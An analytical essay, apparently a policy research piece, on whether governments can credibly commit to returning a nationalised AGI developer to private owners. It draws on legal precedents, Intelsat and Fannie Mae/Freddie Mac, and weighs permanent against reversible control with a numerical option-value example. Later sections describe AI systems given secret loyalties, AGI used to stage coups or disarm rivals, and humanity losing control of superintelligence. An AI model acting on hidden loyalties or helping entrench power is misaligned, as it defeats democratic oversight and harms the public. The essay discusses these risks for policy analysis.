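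One limit protects transfers that have already happened. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court stopped Georgia's legislature from cancelling land grants that an earlier legislature had made. If Congress gave a developer's shares back today, a later Congress could take them again only by paying for them. If it promised to give them back in 2030, the owners would have much less protection. A date in the statute would still help, as a sunset clause does.

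In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that a legislature should be able to protect a statute from repeal by an ordinary majority. They find no convincing basis in the Constitution's text or history for the rule against doing so. They also point out that legislatures already constrain their successors by borrowing money and starting projects that are expensive to abandon. On their view, Congress could require a two-thirds vote to delay a developer's return.

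John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport replied in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that the Constitution's own provisions are hard to change because they needed very broad support to be adopted. A bare majority that entrenched its preferences would get the same protection without that support. Their argument seems the stronger one in the case of AI, because a Congress that could entrench a developer's return to private control by a one-vote majority could just as easily entrench government control. In any case, American courts still hold that a later Congress may repeal an earlier one's ordinary laws.

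### Contracts and *Winstar*

A contract protects the owners more than a statute does, because the government must normally pay damages if it breaks a contract. *Winstar* arose from the collapse in the 1980s of many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. The federal insurer of their deposits could not afford to close all the failing ones, so regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take them over. In return, the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failed institution's debts exceeded its assets, towards the capital that the rules required them to hold.

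In 1989 Congress banned this accounting treatment. Three institutions sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital. The institutions claimed that the government had agreed to bear the cost if the law changed, but they did not ask for an exemption from the new law. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

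One of two defences the government had raised that would matter to an AI developer was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless the contract does so unmistakably. Souter thought the doctrine did not apply, because paying damages would leave Congress free to regulate. Three other justices thought it applied but that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it.

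The other defence was the sovereign acts doctrine. Horowitz, a merchant, bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, but the wartime Railroad Administration stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. In 1925 the Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo was a "public and general" act not aimed at his contract. Souter concluded that the 1989 law was different because Congress knew it would release the government from many of its own promises. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so its authority is uncertain.

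Suppose the government has promised to return a developer to its owners in 2030, and in 2029 Congress extends federal control over every company that trains frontier models. The government would argue that the law was public and general. The owners would answer that only a handful of companies train such models and that Congress knew about the promise. They would have a much better chance of being compensated if the contract required the government to pay even if a change in the law prevented the return.

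Damages can also take a long time. In 1999, a trial judge awarded about $909 million to Glendale, the only institution in *Winstar* that had survived. An appeals court set that award aside, and in 2004 it upheld the final award of about $381 million, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

### The takings clause

Owners without a contract can rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation", generally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. The clause doesn't stop the government from taking the property or require it to give anything back.

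Compensation can cover some of the lasting effects of a temporary takeover. During the Second World War, the army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha, leaving its owner unable to serve customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could recover for the lost value of its customer routes as well as for the use of the building. The owners of an AI developer might use this precedent to claim compensation for lost customers.

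### Divided power, creditors and treaties

Political arrangements can make a promise believable even when no court will enforce it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, gives the best-known example. England's Stuart kings had often failed to repay lenders, and Charles II suspended most debt payments in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and many members of Parliament lent to the government or sympathised with those who did. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

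Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. The new institutions probably mattered, but lenders seem to have wanted years of evidence before they trusted them. The owners of a seized AI developer would have only months to decide whether to trust the government.

Divided power also protects a commitment only if it can be carried out without a new decision. Once Parliament had set aside a tax to repay a loan, the king could not easily divert the money. But if the return of an AI developer needs approval from Congress, the president and a regulator, any one of them can block it.

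An outside creditor can impose a deadline on a government that needs its money. During the Asian financial crisis, South Korea promised the International Monetary Fund that it would sell two failing banks it had taken over. It sold control of one around the end of 1999 and the other in 2002, both later than planned. The United States borrows in its own currency and has no lender that could insist on such a condition.

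Treaties can also commit a government to giving up control. Germany nationalised the gas company Uniper in December 2022 after Russia cut off its supplies. European Union law required the European Commission to approve the rescue, and as a condition of approval Germany agreed to cut its stake from about 99 per cent to no more than 25 per cent plus one share by the end of 2028. The German parliament cannot repeal that condition. In the United States, however, Congress can override a treaty domestically by passing a later statute, although other countries could still object or retaliate.

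Reputation gives a government a reason to keep its commitments even without an outside enforcer. Souter warned that letting the government escape its contracts would damage its "credibility at the bargaining table" and make later deals more expensive. That prospect restrains a government that expects to need many more deals, but it would do much less to restrain officials who believed they already controlled the one developer that mattered.

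### Intelsat

The United States once accepted a reduced role in an important technology on a timetable it had agreed beforehand. In August 1964 it and a group of mostly Western countries signed interim agreements to create Intelsat, which would run a global system of communications satellites. The system was managed by Comsat, a private American company with three presidential appointees on its board, which held about 61 per cent of the votes. New members could dilute Comsat's share, but only to just over 50 per cent.

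The agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, to be followed by a conference, which opened in Washington that February. The members agreed on new terms in May 1971 and began signing them in August. These definitive agreements limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. They allowed Comsat to manage the satellites only under a six-year contract, after which an international staff would take over.

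The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973, about three years later than planned in the interim ones. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the United States could have stalled for longer. It had good reason not to, because the other members owned the ground stations at their end of each link and supplied much of the traffic, and European governments were developing their own satellites.

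The fixed date made the members renegotiate, but their bargaining power probably decided the result. The US government also gave up less than it would by giving up control of an AI developer, because Comsat remained the largest shareholder and American companies still built most of the satellites. Allied governments might get a similar review clause for an American AI project if they supplied something it needed, such as chipmaking equipment. The developer's own shareholders would have much less to withhold.

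### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show what can happen to a temporary takeover when nothing commits the government to end it. The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee payment to investors. They support roughly 70 per cent of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Private shareholders owned both companies until the housing crash. On 6 September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their directors and shareholders. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called this a "time out" while politicians decided the companies' future.

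The Treasury agreed to cover their losses in return for preferred shares that paid 10 per cent a year and warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. By 2012 it had provided $187.5 billion, so the companies owed it about $18.75 billion a year in dividends.

In August 2012, just after both companies had reported profits, the Treasury and the FHFA changed the terms. Starting in 2013, the companies had to hand over each quarter nearly all their net worth above a small reserve. They paid about $130 billion in 2013, roughly seven times what the old terms would have required.

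The Treasury justified this profit sweep by pointing out that the companies had been drawing money from the Treasury to pay it dividends, which the sweep ended. But the Treasury also announced that it did not want the companies to rebuild their capital and return to the market in their old form. The sweep made it much harder for the companies to leave an arrangement the government had called temporary, even though they were now profitable.

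Shareholders sued, but the courts did not return control of the companies to them. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had the statutory power to agree to the sweep. In 2023 a jury in Washington awarded shareholders $612 million because the change had violated their reasonable expectations under the share contracts.

Starting in 2019, the Treasury let the companies keep some of their profits, and from 2021 it let them keep more. *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that they still need about $328 billion of capital before they can leave conservatorship, and that a planned share offering would raise only about $30 billion. By November 2026 the Treasury had collected more than $300 billion from them, which is close to the amount they now lack, although they would have owed large dividends even without the sweep.

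President Trump tried and failed in his first term to end government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). In May 2025 he said he was working on taking the companies public, but the following January he called his earlier failure to sell "a truly great decision" (Murray, 2026, *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs*). By then his administration had found a use for the companies, having them spend about $200 billion on mortgage bonds to push down interest rates. The head of the FHFA boasted that rates fell "boom right away" (Fox Business, *FHFA chief says Trump deployed $200B to slash mortgage rates*).

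On 20 October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Two weeks later the Democrats won Congress, and both companies' shares fell by more than 20 per cent. Reuters' *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent* reported that analysts expected legislative deadlock, which could make a release from government control less likely. The expiry of the Treasury's warrants in September 2028 might force a decision, but the Treasury could exercise them and become the majority owner.

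The government's financial interest only partly explains the delay. Investors treat federal control as an implicit guarantee, and without it they might demand higher returns, which would raise mortgage rates. KIOS attributes the delay to this fear and to disagreement over how to privatise the companies. Layton (2022), in *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?*, blames a handful of policy decisions under four administrations. Officials would have similar grounds for caution about giving up control of an AI developer if hospitals, banks and the military relied on it.

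The government gave up other crisis holdings much sooner. Lawfare notes that the government took warrants in Chrysler in 1980 and sold them at a profit in 1983, and later sold the airline warrants it had received during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials could sell these without redesigning an industry. The government returned even the much larger wartime railroads after 26 months to owners who had kept legal title. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had private shareholders, but the government had no date for giving up control of them and owed nothing for keeping it.

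### What a credible promise needs

A promise to return an AI developer to its owners is credible only if the return happens by default. The owners should keep legal title, and state control should end on a set date, whether or not officials have declared the danger over. Someone who would gain from the return must also be able to enforce it. For an American developer, this would usually mean shareholders with a contract, since foreign courts and creditors have little power over the US government.

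The contract could require the government to pay the owners if it kept control past the agreed date, whatever the reason. At a rate of 5 per cent of the developer's value a year, it would owe about $417 million a month for a $100 billion developer. The government could still stay in control if it saw a serious danger, but the growing bill would give it a reason to leave if it was merely reluctant to let go. Congress would need to authorise such a clause, because federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended payments on their own.

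The government can promise compensation more easily than it can promise to return a developer, partly because courts can enforce a promise to pay. A company that sues the federal government for breach of contract can usually win only money, and the Treasury pays most judgments from a permanent fund without a new vote in Congress. Officials can pay damages without giving up any power, but a court that ordered them to return a developer would have to supervise them when they did not want to comply. It would also have to decide what they must hand over, since the staff and models would have changed.

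A promise of compensation is least likely to secure the developer's release when the government most wants to keep the company. In the invented example, damages of $50 billion would be enough, because the government would lose $5 billion by keeping the company and gain $30 billion by returning it. But if the developer's models became so useful to the military that keeping the company was worth $200 billion, the government could pay the damages and still be $150 billion ahead. The parties could not solve this by setting much higher damages, because courts refuse to enforce damages clauses that they regard as penalties. A contract can still protect the owners' money fairly well, even if it fails to secure the company's independence.

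## Whether control of AGI developers should ever be irreversible

A government that cannot reliably promise to return an AI developer might decide to keep it permanently. Congress can always repeal a statute, so "permanent" control here means control that later voters and governments could not end by ordinary political means. A constitutional amendment might achieve this, and so might breaking up the company so thoroughly that nothing was left to return.

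Hardly anyone defends permanent state ownership of AGI developers outright. The case for it has to be assembled from writers who each hold one of its premises but mostly reject the conclusion.

### The case for permanence

The case for irreversible control rests on how dangerous AGI could be. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that if companies build superintelligent AI soon, the default outcome is that humans lose control of it and probably go extinct. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes rules modelled on the nuclear regime. An international agency would inspect AI development, and only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. Nobody expects the US government to sell its nuclear weapons to a private company, so if AGI is as dangerous, it seems odd to plan for its return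 to private owners.

The obvious objection is that AGI, unlike a bomb, would have many uses. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, predicts that people will use AGI mainly for commerce. Supporters of permanent control can reply that this makes the problem worse. Governments could let companies run nuclear power stations because ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but the same AI model might do a company's accounts and help design a weapon.

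Even so, the nuclear precedent is not permanent enough to support the argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in 1995, but a member can still withdraw with three months' notice.

The second premise is that private companies would resume racing each other once the government released them. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to this view in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the public from unrestrained corporate AI, then gave in to the same market incentives. New private owners would presumably give in too.

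Schneier and Sanders would turn the two companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory on civil-service pay, and public utilities would run the data centres. The proposal sets no date or condition for a return to private ownership, which would be difficult anyway because the shareholders and many of the best-paid researchers would have left. But Schneier and Sanders call AGI a "fanciful" goal, so they are arguing about who should run a useful service rather than how to contain a weapon.

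Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes the premise about racing. Governments can regulate competing developers, and companies sometimes compete on safety by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research. A state project could also race. Merging the Western developers would probably push China to speed up and try harder to steal model weights. Forethought concedes that regulation may fail, and companies gain from being safer only if customers can tell which product is safer. The premise therefore seems plausible, but it applies to governments too. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both lightly regulated companies and a US national project.

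The last premise is that control deters nobody if companies can lobby it away. No prominent author seems to defend it in this form. A developer that expects a control to end can keep staff and plans ready for a quick restart, which weakens deterrence but doesn't eliminate it. The export directive of June 2026 lasted only 18 days, yet Anthropic made lasting promises to get it lifted.

Permanence would not end lobbying either, because developers that could not lobby for an end to state control would still lobby over how officials used it. The R Street Institute quotes Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public interest with the companies it regulates. Kahn later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, and according to R Street he concluded that its capture was too entrenched for anything short of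 abolition. Congress could abolish the board, but it would not have that remedy if control of AI developers were permanent.

### The case against permanence

A state with sole command of AGI might escape elections and courts. Forethought expected in a 2024 note that a single Western project would have no domestic rivals with the skill to expose wrongdoing, and would work more closely with the president than several projects could. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems replaced them, a leader would need only the systems' obedience. Developers could also give the systems a secret loyalty that outsiders would struggle to detect.

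Private ownership carries a similar risk. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could then ignore the board and become a dictator in practice. For that reason, it favors a project led by several democratic governments if the first AGI project is likely to become a world government. But it points out that a government starts with far more force than a company and can step in before the company becomes too powerful. No domestic institution could do the same to a government that controlled both the army and the only AGI.

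R Street also warns that officials could use a government stake in an AI developer to press it to change its models' answers, much as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. It therefore rejects even small government stakes and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. A new government could stop such pressure, but if the state's ownership were permanent, a later government could resume it.

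Early judgments about AGI may also be wrong. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, tentatively favours building AGI through a coalition led by the United States. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. If Congress had made his original plan permanent, it could not have changed the plan in response to these doubts.

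Belfield's plan has a similar weakness. He finds the nuclear comparison appealing partly because advanced chips are scarce. Many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

Supporters of permanent control can answer that giving it up may be just as final a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that people could not undo a loss of control over AI more powerful than themselves. If the government released a developer that then caused such a disaster, it could not correct the mistake. How much weight this deserves depends on the size of the risk. Forethought, which puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, thinks a single Western project would probably do more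 harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. Someone who shared Barnett and Scher's much darker view might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to avoid such a catastrophe.

### An example of option value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government takes control of the AGI developers in one period and learns before the next whether the state can be trusted with them. If the state can be trusted (probability 0.8), control is worth 10. If it cannot, continued control is worth −30, but a government that can end control loses only 5. Never taking control is worth 0.

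| Type of control | State is trustworthy (0.8) | State is not trustworthy (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Reversible, and ended only when it should be | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Reversible, but wrongly abandoned 30 per cent of the time in the good case | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |

Reversible control that works well is worth 5 more than permanent control. Economists call this difference option value, because it comes from being able to choose later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley wild can still develop it after learning more about its value, but cannot restore it after building there. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this choice counts against building, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

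The option to reverse has value only if the government learns something in time and acts on it correctly. In the last row, lobbying or complacency leads it to abandon good control 30 per cent of the time, with a payoff of −20 each time. The average in the good case falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and reversible control becomes worse than never taking control. With these numbers, permanent control is the better choice once the rate of wrongful abandonment exceeds about 21 per cent.

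A government could reduce that rate by slowing exit, for example by requiring an independent safety review and two votes a year apart. Suppose this cut wrongful abandonment to 10 per cent but doubled the loss in the bad case to 10, because an untrustworthy state would stay in control for longer. The expected value would be 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20)) + 0.2 × (−10) = 3.6, which is still better than permanent control. The premise about lobbying therefore supports a demanding exit procedure more than it supports ruling out exit.

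Permanent control also requires much more confidence in the state than reversible control does. In this example, permanent control is better than never taking control only if the chance that the state is trustworthy exceeds three in four. If control is reversible and officials end it only when they should, the threshold is one in three.

Option value sometimes favours state control over private development. A company cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them, so the need to keep options open can justify temporary control to prevent publication.

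### Banning an activity and owning a company

A permanent ban on a dangerous activity is much easier to defend than permanent state ownership of the companies that might carry it out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, and governments did not have to take over the drug industry to comply with it. A ban like this denies the weapon to the state as well as to everyone else, whereas owning an AGI developer gives the state the AGI. An unnecessary ban would delay any benefits of the technology, but it would give the state no new power to resist repeal.

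Representative Casar and Senator Sanders propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers have good reason to believe that work could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. Under their proposal, governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip monitoring and institutions needed to stop development on demand, and they could do so without deciding in advance to use it.

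Barnett and Scher also rate the chance that the world gets stuck with a harmful arrangement, such as a lasting dictatorship, as medium under a halt and high under a US national project. These ratings are their own judgments, but the ordering seems right, because a national project would create the capability that a dictator would want.

A ban still needs enforcement, and a body that could stop any large training run would itself be powerful. The enforcers might also exempt themselves. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors who could look for it. A ban on dangerous AI would have to let outsiders inspect government data centres as well as private ones.

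### How AGI could make control permanent

Most ways of ending state control depend on officials obeying a vote, a statute or a court. They usually obey, partly because police, soldiers and civil servants might refuse to work for a government that disobeyed. A government with AGI could depend much less on those people, so control might become permanent in practice even if the law still provided a way to end it.

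Forethought's note on world government describes how control of an AGI project could become irreversible. The project's governing board decides what rules the AGI follows and makes the final decision when the rules are unclear or need changing. The AGI then speeds up AI research so much that the project can automate most of the economy or disarm its rivals. After that, the project might give power back, for example by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice". Forethought treats this scenario as speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project needs outside help.

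Such control could also outlive the people who established it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI with the power to enforce a constitution. Its operators keep copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Death has limited how long rulers' values could last, but an AGI of this kind could enforce those values indefinitely.

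The two-period example can include this danger. Let r be the probability that the government can still end control after it goes wrong. If officials never abandon good control by mistake, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [−5r − 30(1 − r)] = 2 + 5r

If the exit is certain to work (r = 1), reversible control is worth 7, as before. If the chance of a working exit is one in five (r = 0.2), its value falls to 3. If the chance is zero, reversible control is worth the same as permanent control, even if the statute provides for an exit.

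### Keeping an exit open

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards in case the US government centralises AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new models. Staff could formally dissent anonymously through a representative, and could trigger an emergency pause themselves. The project would also prepare a response to an attempted power grab from within. In a 2024 note, Forethought doubts that a centralised project would respect such checks once it had enormous power. These checks would probably work best early on, while the project still needed its staff.

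MacAskill's international plan would give foreign governments some of the checks on the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founding countries would share 15 per cent. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government could use a kill switch on the project's data centres. The members would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to agree before anyone could use them. MacAskill admits that the United States might well refuse the shared kill switches. In a milder version, each country could destroy only its own chips.

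The treaty would be explicitly temporary. Its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This deadline is weak because the draft sets no consequence for missing it. Amending the treaty or passing the technology to private companies would also take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States alone could block either. Intelsat, on which MacAskill modelled the plan, kept its interim terms for about three years longer than intended. A country that dominated an AGI project would probably have less reason to compromise after AGI arrived than before.

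Under another Forethought proposal, governments would start negotiating when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while they drafted treaties. Intelsat's members took more than two years to negotiate their permanent terms, so governments would need to settle most of the text before the pause began.

An exit is also more likely to work if other developers survive. Forethought's 2024 note suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Where development stayed private, the leading company might have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Either rule would leave people outside the leading project who could recognise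 abuses and continue the work if the government gave up control.

A sharing rule would leave more companies holding powerful models, which would give thieves more targets. That risk may be acceptable for a model that finds software flaws, since defenders can use it to repair them. But it would be too great for a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus, so any such rule would need an exception for capabilities that dangerous.
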